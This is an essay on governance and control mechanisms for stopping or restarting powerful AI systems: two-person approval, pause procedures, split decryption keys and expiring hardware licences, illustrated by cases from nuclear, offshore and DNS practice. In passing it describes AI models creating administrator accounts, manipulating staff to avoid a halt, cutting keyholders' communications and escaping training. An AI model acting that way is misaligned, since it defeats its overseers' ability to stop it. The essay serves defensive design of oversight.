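The procedure for changing a missile's target is a fairly close precedent. Adkins's *ICBM Command and Control* describes how a second launch centre continually checks the data the first sends to the missile, and any mismatch aborts the change. The Department of Defense's manual treats the safety rules themselves similarly. The armed services may impose stricter limits on their own, but they need wider approval to change the rules. One person could therefore narrow an AI system's permissions, but widening them would require two people.

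Permissions often grow in small steps. Two people who see only the current request may approve the tenth harmless-looking extension without noticing how much the ten allow together. The second person should see the full list of what the system can already do, as well as the new request.

#### When the system can imitate the second person

For missiles, the two-person rule depends on the insider being human, because one person can't be at both switches at once. An AI system with two stolen accounts can supply both approvals. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's models created administrator accounts during the July attack. To approve restarts, copying or wider permissions, the two people should therefore use something the system can't operate, such as physical keys in separate rooms. They also need some information that hasn't passed through the system.

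## Staff who can stop the system on the spot

The engineer who first notices a problem could have the power to stop the system alone. The engineer would halt it at once and explain afterwards, and someone more senior would decide whether it may run again. This is fast, but it lets dozens or even hundreds of unelected technicians interrupt a system that the state may badly need.

Current American policy gives little guidance on this. President Trump's order of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier systems but, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, does not name anyone who may order a deployment halted.

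### A pause procedure for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a right could work if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, into one project under its control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this.

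Her procedure starts when a technical worker suspects that a model in training poses an extreme and imminent danger. The model might be trying to break out of its training environment, or it might have become persuasive enough to manipulate the staff. Even the most junior worker can have the training run halted immediately.

The worker goes to a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff take turns as the contact and stay away from the model while on duty, so that it can't talk them out of acting.

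Within an hour, the worker sends a written justification to two internal teams, one that checks compliance with the safety rules and one that estimates risks. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. If nobody resolves the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training.

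The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, chosen much as the president and Senate choose nuclear safety commissioners. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. The board would therefore have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites but can only make recommendations that the Department of Energy may reject. Before training resumes, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority to resume. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so some pauses could last a long time.

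It is less clear what happens by default when the board is split. If a longer pause needs approval, training presumably resumes when the approval doesn't come. But if resuming needs a supermajority, training stays off. Suppose three of five members want to resume and the rule requires four. Neither side has enough votes, since only two members support extending the pause and three are too few to end it. For a training run, the safer default is to stay off, because no hospital or air defence command depends on an unfinished model.

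### One contact for the president and the staff

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the president order a halt without anyone's agreement, because the government's leaders may be the first to learn of some reasons to stop, such as a rival state's alarm at American progress. The data centres in her plan have no connection to outside networks, for security, so the president can't use a remote switch and has to send the order through the same contact who acts for the technical staff.

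That makes the contact a single point of failure. If the contact falls ill, or has joined a faction that wants training to continue, neither the president nor the engineers have an authorised way to stop it. If the contact fails to act in 10 percent of emergencies, as in the earlier examples, the overall failure rate will be at least 10 percent, however alert the engineers are. A second contact in another room, who could also act alone, would cut that minimum to 1 percent if the two failed independently. The engineers could also have a switch in the machine room for use when neither contact answers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that pausing a training run is technically simple, but getting permission takes time.

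Isolating the contact gives only partial protection against a persuasive model. The engineers who work with the model every day have to raise the alarm, and it could persuade them that nothing is wrong. Isolation also leaves the contact unable to judge the engineers' claims. This does no harm as long as the contact carries out their requests, but if the contact starts asking for proof, a shutdown also needs the approval of someone who knows less than the engineers.

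Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling urgent reports to top officials on CRITIC, a US government system for sending critical intelligence, set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took to get this intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. State Department exercises aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. In 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could transmit it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the NSA could also run the AI version, but it would be a poor choice if the dangerous system were its own.

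### Reactors, rockets and workplaces

A nuclear reactor's operators can shut it down by hand, or *scram* it, without asking the plant's management. When essential safety equipment falls below its minimum required performance, a US plant must shut down or take a remedial step that its technical specifications allow, according to federal regulations reproduced on CustomsMobile. In an emergency where following the licence would endanger the public, staff may depart from it if no permitted action would clearly protect people as well, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The departure needs approval from at least a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator, so the decision can stay in the control room.

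After an unplanned shutdown, a nuclear plant's managers normally approve the restart once staff have reviewed the cause. A poor review can leave a fault in place. At the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators then found that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier. An operator had happened to press the manual control at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure and the plant restarted with the fault still there.

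US nuclear regulators count unplanned scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), including manual ones, and look more closely at a plant that has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation. The count encourages careful maintenance, but it could also make an operator hesitate to shut down the reactor.

At American military launch ranges, a safety officer watches each rocket's path and can destroy it if it crosses limits drawn up before the flight. The officer works for the range, not the rocket's owner, and so has little stake in the mission's success. Many newer rockets carry automatic systems that make the same decision. The flight can't be restarted, so a false alarm is expensive. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, launched from New Zealand, after four minutes because ground equipment that a contractor had set up wrongly had stopped relaying data.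 The rocket was on course. A destruct order can also take effect too slowly. On the first full Starship flight, in April 2023, the charges fired but the rocket held together for about 40 more seconds.

On a Toyota production line, any worker who suspects a problem with quality or safety can pull a cord to stop the line. A team leader comes to help, and the line restarts when they have dealt with the problem. Because workers use the cord for small defects as well as real dangers, pulling it doesn't have to take courage.

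Workers elsewhere often have a narrower right. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the rule lets someone decline their own work but not halt a whole project. An engineer who relied on it could leave the data centre but could not shut down the model.

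American offshore rules adopted in 2013 come closer to what an AI project would need. Everyone on an oil or gas installation may stop work that poses an imminent danger to people or the environment, and those told to stop must do so at once. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the installation decides the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing. The rules followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which confusion over who could disconnect the rig was one of many failures.

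### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform connected by pipelines to two neighbours, Tartan and Claymore. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, leaking fuel exploded. A control-room operator pressed the emergency stop before escaping, but the neighbouring platforms kept pumping, although their crews could see the fire. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) attributes the accident's severity largely to oil and gas from ruptured pipelines and the loss of nearly all the platform's emergency systems in the first explosion.

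*"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) summarises the evidence given to Lord Cullen's official inquiry. A valve on Piper's main oil pipeline may not have closed fully, which would have let oil flow back and feed the fire. At 22:20 the flames burst the gas pipeline from Tartan, and a fireball more than 150 metres across engulfed the platform. A second gas pipeline failed at about 22:50. The third, from Claymore, failed at about 23:20, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

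Each platform had a manager who was legally in charge of it, but the managers of Tartan and Claymore waited for orders from shore. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that their crews didn't feel empowered to shut down production without those orders. Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* attributes the wait to company pressure to keep producing. The first explosion had also cut communications between the platforms, so Piper couldn't tell its neighbours how bad things were.

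An earlier shutdown might not have saved the platform. The three pipelines together held nearly 2,000 tonnes of gas, and nobody could have emptied them in time. The engineering blog moonmetrix also makes this point, but adds that closing the oil lines would probably have helped. That seems right for the later stages of the fire. The first gas pipeline burst after only 20 minutes, so the neighbours would have had to act almost immediately to affect that rupture.

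A state-run AI system may rely on other sites, such as another agency whose servers supply it with data or computing power. If the system's own staff are locked out, people at those sites may be the only ones who can limit the damage. They would need clear authority to cut their own links without waiting for a request that might never come.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The crew of Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, could press an emergency button to seal the well and disconnect the rig. On the night of 20 April 2010, nobody pressed the button until after the rig had exploded. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days.

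Most of the clock times here come from the official inquiry by the offshore regulator now called BSEE. The times in the Coast Guard's inquiry are about two minutes later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:41 to 9:42 p.m. | Drilling mud from the well reaches the rig floor. The crew sends the flow to a device that separates out the gas. |
| About 9:45 | An assistant driller telephones a senior colleague to say the well is blowing out. |
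| About 9:48 | The bridge feels a jolt and gas alarms go off. The first explosion follows within about a minute. |
| After the explosions | The subsea supervisor presses the disconnect button, but the system has no hydraulic power. |
| About five minutes later | The captain asks the installation manager for permission to disconnect, and gets it. |
| About 10:00 | The general alarm sounds. |

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a rig where the installation manager was in charge while it was attached to a well, and the captain took over between wells or in an emergency. A clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, allowed this arrangement to stand. When the explosions began, nobody formally transferred command. The subsea supervisor came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting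 the rig from the well. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The supervisor pressed the button anyway, encouraged by a representative of the oil company BP. By the time the captain had obtained permission and passed on the order to disconnect, the supervisor had already tried.

The captain did not know that he had the authority to disconnect. BSEE found that Transocean's emergency manual gave him no defined role in the decision. The procedures of Transocean, which owned the rig, assigned the decision to the driller, who was closer to the well, but there was no evidence that anyone had tried to disconnect from the driller's panel.

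The argument on the bridge probably made little difference, since the explosions seem to have disabled the system already. The more harmful delay came between 9:41 and the first explosion, when people with clear authority to disconnect did not do so. The driller and others on the rig floor died, so their reasons are hard to establish. BSEE lists their failure to disconnect sooner as a possible contributing cause of the disaster.

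The crew didn't shut down the engines either, although engines that suck in gas can ignite it. About 20 gas alarms went off within minutes. The officer who saw them spoke to the engine control room but didn't mention the gas nearby, and she had never been trained for so many alarms at once. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. The gas detectors could have stopped the engines automatically, but nobody had set them to. Stopping the engines is dangerous too, because a floating rig needs them to hold position and to move away from a burning well. An air defence command that relied on an AI system would face a similar risk in shutting it down.

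### Sabotage and needless halts

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that an insider could use safety as a pretext for slowing the project down. Her main reply is that any pause longer than an hour needs senior approval. She also considers allowing staff only to request a pause, with the compliance or risk team reviewing each request. Even a quick review would be too slow if an AI system could improve itself radically within minutes or hours, a possibility she calls speculative but doesn't rule out.

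The one-hour limit works well for training. If a saboteur halted the run for an hour every day, the project would lose about 4 percent of its time, and the saboteur would have to sign a new justification each day. The same person could do far more harm by copying the weights.

Letting one staff member stop the system works much less well when the system is in use. An enemy who had recruited one technician at an air defence command would need the system off only for the hour of the attack. The two-person exception for shutdowns that could kill people is the better rule there.

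Needless halts are a larger problem than sabotage, because honest people cause them. Suppose 200 staff can each stop the system, and each does so in 1 percent of false alarms. If they act independently, about 87 percent of false alarms end in a halt, or about 87 halts a year if there are 100 false alarms. This is tolerable for a training run if each halt lasts an hour, since 87 hours is about 1 percent of a year. There would probably be fewer halts in practice, because colleagues would talk to one another before acting.

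Deepwater Horizon shows how people may respond to frequent false alarms. The rig's chief electronics technician said it was standard practice to inhibit certain gas detectors, so that they reported to a control panel without sounding an alarm that might wake sleeping crew. The chief electrician had heard that another safety system, which cut electrical power when ventilation failed, had been bypassed for five years. An AI project that halted too often might likewise raise its thresholds until the halts stopped, and the drop in halts would look like an improvement.

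### Pressure not to use the right

The safety record gives more reason to worry about people failing to stop a system than about people stopping it too often. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test of June 2026. The crews of Tartan and Claymore kept producing even though they could see another platform burning. They weren't reckless, but stopping would have been very expensive, and their superiors might have disagreed.

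The presence of superiors can make this worse. BP and Transocean executives were visiting Deepwater Horizon on the night of the blowout, and the U.S. Coast Guard suggests their presence may explain why the crew didn't sound the general alarm after two detectors activated, although procedure required it. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) recommends broad pause-and-stop rights in research projects but cautions that, without a supportive safety culture, powerful members of an organisation can easily override those rights.

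Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger legal protection for staff who speak up. US law already protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger may be hard to prove when a model hasn't yet done anything. She suggests considering a lower standard that would protect staff who reasonably believe speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. For less urgent disputes, she wants a formal dissent channel in which a surrogate can speak for an anonymous employee. Several agencies have such channels, though staff who use them have occasionally faced retaliation despite rules against it. Staying anonymous is harder in an emergency, because the worker has to approach the contact and justify the halt within the hour.

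Training may help too. Airlines began teaching junior crew members to challenge their captains after accidents in the 1970s in which poor communication played a part. An AI project could hold drills in which a junior engineer has to halt a run while a director objects. The drills should be unannounced. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, fire drills took place at the same time every week, and drilling staff were excused. The Coast Guard concluded that this routine may have made the crew complacent.

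Fixed triggers would relieve staff of some of the burden. A reactor operator who shuts down because a reading has crossed a limit doesn't have to persuade anyone that the danger is real. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works similarly. A project could also promise not to penalize staff for halts that turn out to be needless, and keep such halts out of performance reviews.

None of this protects an engineer who halts the system because the government is misusing it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure, the engineer's justification could reach a senior official of that government within hours. The board would help little, because she limits it as far as possible to technical safety and excludes the dangers of concentrated power from her proposal. In such cases, the engineer would need a way to send the justification to someone outside the executive branch, and the halt would have to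 last until that person had read it.

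## Split keys and permission that expires

An engineer who halts a system because the government is misusing it needs the halt to last. A written rule can require two of three keyholders to agree before a restart, but an official who controls the servers can ignore it. The rule is harder to ignore if the operators encrypt the model weights and split the decryption key among the keyholders, because nobody can then load the model from the encrypted copy until enough of them contribute their pieces.

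### Dividing a secret

The usual method of splitting a key dates from 1979. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution instead uses the geometric fact that two points fix a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point.

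Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 5 + 3x. All the sums are modulo 11, which means adding or subtracting 11 until the result lies between 0 and 10. The keyholders receive the line's height at three points:

- Keyholder 1 gets 5 + 3 = 8.
- Keyholder 2 gets 5 + 6 = 11, which becomes 0.
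- Keyholder 3 gets 5 + 9 = 14, which becomes 3.

The secret is the line's height at x = 0, which nobody receives. Keyholders 1 and 2 can work it out from their shares. The line goes from 8 to 0 in one step, so its slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from 8 is 8 − 3 = 5, so the secret is 5. Keyholders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 0 is −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Keyholders 1 and 3 get the same answer.

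Keyholder 1, acting alone, knows only that the line passes through the point (1, 8). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 1, the slope would be 7. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how fast the keyholder's computer is. Real systems replace 11 with an enormous prime number, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong. To require more than two keyholders, they use a curve instead of a line, since it takes three points to determine a parabola, four to determine a cubic, and so on.

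A two-of-three scheme survives one lost share and one stolen copy at the same time. The two keyholders who still have their shares can recover the secret, and the thief learns nothing about it from a single share. But the basic scheme doesn't check for false shares. If keyholder 2 hands in 1 instead of 0, keyholders 1 and 2 will calculate a secret of 4, with no sign that it is wrong. If keyholder 3 joins in, the three points no longer lie on one line, so everyone can tell that a share is false, though not whose.

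The basic scheme also rebuilds the whole secret on one machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy it. Some systems avoid this by having each keyholder's computer do part of the decryption, so the complete key never exists in one place.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented use of split keys is to protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the addresses are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through a function called IANA.

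IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven *crypto officers* to activate the device that contains the key. Each of the two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, has its own seven officers. The officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists people from Chile, Sri Lanka, Sweden, Tanzania and Zimbabwe among them. They cannot be directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, which signs the root zone day to day.

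| Who | What they hold | How many it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The ceremony administrator and a colleague | Access to the secure room | Both |
| Safe controllers | Access to the safes for the device and the smart cards | A different person for each safe |
| Crypto officers | A metal key to a deposit box inside the site, which contains a smart card | Three of the site's seven |
| Recovery key shareholders | A smart card with a fragment of the key that protects the backups | Five of seven, after a disaster |

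RIPE NCC (2020) explains that the officers take home only the metal keys, while the smart cards that activate the device stay in the safe. IANA's policy sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344 and publishes it. Unlike the eight zeros of the Minuteman missiles, this PIN is not treated as a secret, and the system relies on the safes, the cards and the witnesses for protection.

The officers usually meet four times a year for a *key ceremony*, in which the device signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. Three officers must stay while the device is active, and IANA broadcasts the ceremony online.

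#### The safe that would not open

IANA had scheduled a ceremony in El Segundo for 12 February 2020. The day before, one of the old locks failed while technicians were replacing the locks on the safes, and the device was stuck inside. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a first-hand account by one of the officers, describes how a locksmith drilled into the safe. The job took two days instead of the expected few hours. Three officers, the minimum for a ceremony, were able to stay, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) records that the ceremony began at 5 p.m. on 15 February.

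Internet users noticed nothing, because Verisign would not need the keys from the ceremony until April. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to the Virginia site. The officers were there and willing, but a k-of-n rule does not protect against the failure of a single lock that they all depend on.

#### The ceremony without the keyholders

By March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic had stopped most officers from travelling to the next ceremony, and the existing signatures would expire at the start of July. Domain Incite explained that computers that check signatures might then stop finding websites. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*).

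Kim Davies, the head of IANA, proposed a ceremony attended only by staff. The officers would send in their metal keys, or staff would drill open the deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a technical mailing list that using the credentials without the officers there "will shatter confidence" in the whole model.

IANA went ahead with the ceremony on 23 April. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), seven people were in the building. The officers had sent their items separately to different members of staff and watched online. The device signed nine months of keys instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

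ICANN's choice was reasonable and very public, and IANA had consulted the officers, who broadly supported it. Still, the device only checked for three valid smart cards, so it worked even though people from one organisation were using all of them. A state that split the key to its AI system among a court, a legislature and a ministry would probably want a similar emergency procedure, and ministry staff might end up with all three shares. If the programme was secret, outsiders couldn't watch this happen, as they could with ICANN's broadcast.

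Replacing a key can also take much longer than using one. IANA generated the current root key in April 2024, but it did not start authenticating Verisign's signing keys until 11 October 2026, because computers around the world first had to be set up to trust it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went as planned, although ICANN was looking into reports that some systems were affected. AI chips with a keyholder's public key built in could take just as long to update if the matching private key were stolen.

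### The election nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members are experts in this technology, lost the result of its leadership election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the votes required all three parts. The association had chosen this rule so that no two trustees could collude to read individual ballots or work out the result.

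Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). It voided the election and scheduled a second vote from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025), with a two-of-three rule and clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned, and the association named its president, Michel Abdalla, to replace him.

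If each trustee has a 1 percent chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule fails in about 3 percent of elections and a two-of-three rule in about 0.03 percent. But readers commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that a two-of-three rule lets two trustees collude. One reader suggested three of five, which tolerates two lost keys and still defeats two colluders, but requires five people who will look after a key properly.

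The IACR could vote again, but a government that lost the key to its only copy of a model's weights would have deleted the model. Under a three-of-three rule, any one keyholder could do this on purpose by destroying a share. Deletion should always require two people, as it does under a two-of-three rule.

Drills should cover the shares too. IANA makes its recovery shareholders prove every year that they still have their cards. For an AI system, a trial decryption of a harmless file would be a better test, because a shareholder may still have a card that no longer works.

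### After the weights are unlocked

The key shares control access only to a locked copy of the weights. Once the keyholders unlock the weights and the model is running, the chips hold a usable copy in memory. A keyholder who later changes their mind can destroy their share, but this won't stop the model. Anyone who has copied the unlocked weights in the meantime can also keep using them without the shares.

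The root key has less of this problem because it does one small job inside one device, for a few hours, with three officers in the room. A frontier model may run for months on thousands of chips, and no court or legislature could keep someone beside them all that time.

Split keys therefore do little to enforce who may stop a system, but they can enforce who may restart it. If a duty officer cuts the power, the chips lose the weights held in their memory. A minister who wants to restart the system then needs enough keyholders to unlock the stored copy, unless someone has kept an unlocked one.

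### Permission that runs out

Keyholders can control a running system by giving it permission that lapses unless they renew it. Mark Nitzberg's chips, for example, need a message from the authorities every minute. The root key's signatures also expire. IANA's policy limits each one to 21 days, so a ceremony produces a series of short permissions rather than one long one.

An AI chip could require a regularly renewed licence to keep running. The chip, or a security processor attached to it, stores a public key that lets it check the keyholders' signatures but not forge them. To request a licence, it sends out a random number. If enough keyholders agree, they sign a licence that contains this number, the chip's identity and a length of time. The chip checks the signature and starts a countdown of that length. If the countdown reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip stops computing.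 The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old licence. The countdown has to run inside the protected hardware because the operator could turn back an outside clock. A whole data centre could use the same procedure, with the licence controlling the power supply instead of a chip.

#### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts for a time T and begins when the last one ends, and the keyholders decide at a random moment to stop the system. It stops when the current licence runs out, which takes T at most and T/2 on average. A shorter licence stops the system sooner but requires more renewals, and each renewal can go wrong.

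The table assumes that one renewal in 10,000 fails by accident, an illustrative figure.

| Licence length T | Longest wait for a stop | Average wait | Accidental stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | About one a week |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | About one every 14 months |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | About one every 27 years |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | About one every 800 years |

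The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because a renewal that needs several people to meet will fail more often than an automatic message. Failures may also coincide, since a fire at the office that signs the licences could stop every chip at once.

An operator can reduce accidental stops by renewing early. If a licence lasts 24 hours but the keyholders renew it every 12, the system survives a breakdown in the renewal process of up to 12 hours, but a refusal takes between 12 and 24 hours to stop the system, 18 on average. The average delay is T/2 only if the operator leaves no margin for a late renewal, in which case even a failed lock like the one in El Segundo could cause an outage.

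#### Shortcuts that lengthen T

Three officials can't sign a licence every minute. They would soon either let a server do it for them or sign a large batch in advance, and both shortcuts weaken their control.

If a server renews the licences automatically, the system goes back to running until somebody switches the server off, even though nobody decided to change the default. A state could limit this problem with two levels of permission. Two of three keyholders would authorise the server for a week at a time, the server would issue one-hour licences, and any one keyholder could order it to stop. The system would stop within an hour of such an order, or by the end of the week if all the keyholders disappeared.

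Batches have a different problem, because signatures made in advance still work after the signers stop signing. Each root key signature lasts no more than 21 days, but a ceremony normally produces enough for a quarter. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists a ceremony on 12 November 2026 for the first quarter of 2027. If every officer refused to attend from the next day onwards, the supply would still last until the end of March, more than four months later. In April 2020 the supply grew to nine months. This slack is useful for a website directory, and is why the broken safe did no harm. But it would defeat the purpose of an off-switch, because the real length of T is the time until the operator uses up the last licence already signed.

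Under its rules, IANA keeps extra signatures in its own secure storage and releases them to Verisign only as their time approaches. As a partial remedy, the keyholders of an AI system could likewise keep the unused licences away from the operator, but someone would then have to guard the licences and decide when to release each one.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

The root key ceremonies show that devices requiring several smart cards work in practice. NVIDIA's AI chips also offer *confidential computing*, which runs software in a protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to inspect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that this could restrict a chip to code that two governments have both approved. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

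The closest thing to a licensed AI chip is a proposal called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A secure processor paired with each AI chip could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with or save snapshots of its memory. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the mechanisms in their survey to need years of research.

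Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance* in July 2025. They judged that governments could not yet verify each other's compliance with rules for computing inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. For detecting and responding to emergencies, they said only "maybe", even after those five years. These estimates concern rival governments checking each other, which is harder than checking one's own contractor. Even so, a state that wanted licensed frontier chips in late 2026 should expect to have to develop them.

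It could build a cruder version immediately. Software that manages the servers could shut down the model when a licence expires, or a timer could cut the power to the racks and their backup supply unless someone resets it. Either would shut down the model if keyholders forgot to renew permission or were missing. Both would be much weaker against an administrator who wanted to remove them, or a model that had given itself administrator access.

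Any such device is hardest to protect from the owner of the building. A criminal gang might get an hour with a chip, but a government that runs its own data centre has years, its own laboratories and perhaps the manufacturer's help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical inspections can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors from outside the operating agency could check the timers and seals, but only if the agency let them in.

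### What silence should mean

If a model has cut its keyholders' communications, or a faction has locked up the judges who hold the shares, nobody can send a stop order. A system whose licence expires unless renewed is safer in both cases because it stops without an order. During a war, however, the keyholders may be silent because enemy missiles have hit their offices, and the licence could then expire when the country badly needs its air defence system to keep running.

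Let d be the chance that the system is dangerous, given that the keyholders have fallen silent. Stopping is the better default if d times the harm of failing to stop exceeds (1 − d) times the harm of stopping wrongly. If failing to stop would do 20 times as much harm as stopping wrongly, the system should stop whenever d is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If the two harms are equal, d has to exceed 50 percent. Nobody knows these numbers well, but a research model with no outside users should clearly stop by default. So should a model that has just received new permissions, since its operators know little about how it will use them. A hospital system with a long record and no good fallback should keep running, at least for the first day or two.

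The licence can cover only some of a system's functions. A defence system could lose internet access and the ability to copy files after an hour without renewal, but keep sorting radar tracks for a week.

The default also determines who gains power by doing nothing. If a system runs until it is stopped, delay helps the operator. A minister who wants to keep it on can leave a keyholder's post vacant, postpone a meeting or ignore calls. Permission that expires unless renewed gives the advantage to whoever wants the system off. If renewal needs two of three signatures, two keyholders can shut the system down by not signing, and if it needs all three, one can. They don't have to accuse anyone or produce evidence. They could also ask for something in return for their signatures, and the threat to withhold them gets stronger as the licence runs out.

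An expiring licence gives the government a reason to fill vacancies and keep keyholders within reach, because it needs their signatures, but also a reason to write a generous emergency procedure. IANA's policy requires an emergency procedure in case too few keyholders are available, and it would be hard to run a vital AI system without one. A sensible version might let a reduced number of keyholders approve a single short extension, during which the system's functions would be limited.

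Keyholders would find it harder to avoid responsibility by staying silent if everyone could see whose signature was missing. The IACR's election page showed which two trustees had uploaded their parts of the decryption and which one had not. A renewal record could do the same for an AI system, with each keyholder required to sign, refuse in writing or report that they can't act. Others could then question a refusal, and if a keyholder didn't reply at all, someone would check whether they were safe.

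## Keys held by several governments

Giving allied governments a key is one way to restrain a state that might misuse its own AI system, because the state can't dismiss another country's prime minister for refusing to sign a renewal, as it could one of its own officials. However, an ally would have its own interests, and much of the equipment would be on another country's territory.

The United States and its allies faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain deployed missiles in Britain that neither country was supposed to fire alone. NATO members then spent several years discussing a jointly crewed fleet but never built it.

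### Thor missiles in Britain

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor* dates the Thor missiles' service in England from June 1959 to August 1963. The 60 missiles had a range of about 1,500 miles. Royal Air Force crews operated them, and American officers controlled the warheads.

*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the British and American governments shared control over missile launches. Their agreement of February 1958 made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Orders travelled down separate British and American chains of command to the launch site, where a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

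The American veto was weaker than that of the British, who staffed the sites. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions. The missiles never had coded locks, so Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed them in a crisis. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched without the British, because only one American took part in each launch.

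The need for speed also weakened American control. Planners first meant to store the warheads separately, but the missiles would then have taken 24 to 57 hours to get ready, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted. British intelligence expected only a day's warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the governments decided to fit the warheads. A briefing for the US secretary of state had pointed out that "the only real control" would then be one of the firing keys. Control over encrypted model weights could weaken for the same reason. If several governments need a day to unlock them, the armed forces will want a copy that is already unlocked.

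A joint decision also requires both governments to be reachable. Sir Kenneth Cross, who led Britain's Bomber Command during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, recalled that he could not reach either the Air Ministry or the American Strategic Air Command, but one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact.

The dual keys let Britain prevent a launch of these 60 missiles, but not launch them on its own. They also gave it no say over American missiles elsewhere. A foreign key to one AI system would likewise give its holder no control over the host's other systems.

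### The Multilateral Force

In December 1960 the United States offered NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles if the Europeans found a way to manage them. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) explains that the offer's purpose was mainly political. Europeans doubted that America would use its nuclear weapons to defend them, and some analysts feared that West Germany would build its own. The plan later changed to surface ships with crews from several countries.

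President Kennedy's guidelines for the negotiations proposed that a committee could fire the fleet's missiles only by unanimous vote, so any member could have blocked their use. This worried the West Germans, because other European countries could have vetoed the use of the weapons on German territory. An Italian foreign ministry memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Procedure for the decision to use nuclear weapons* (1961), contains a different rule, which required a majority that included the United States for any use other than a response to an attack. This would have removed the smaller allies' vetoes and kept the American one.

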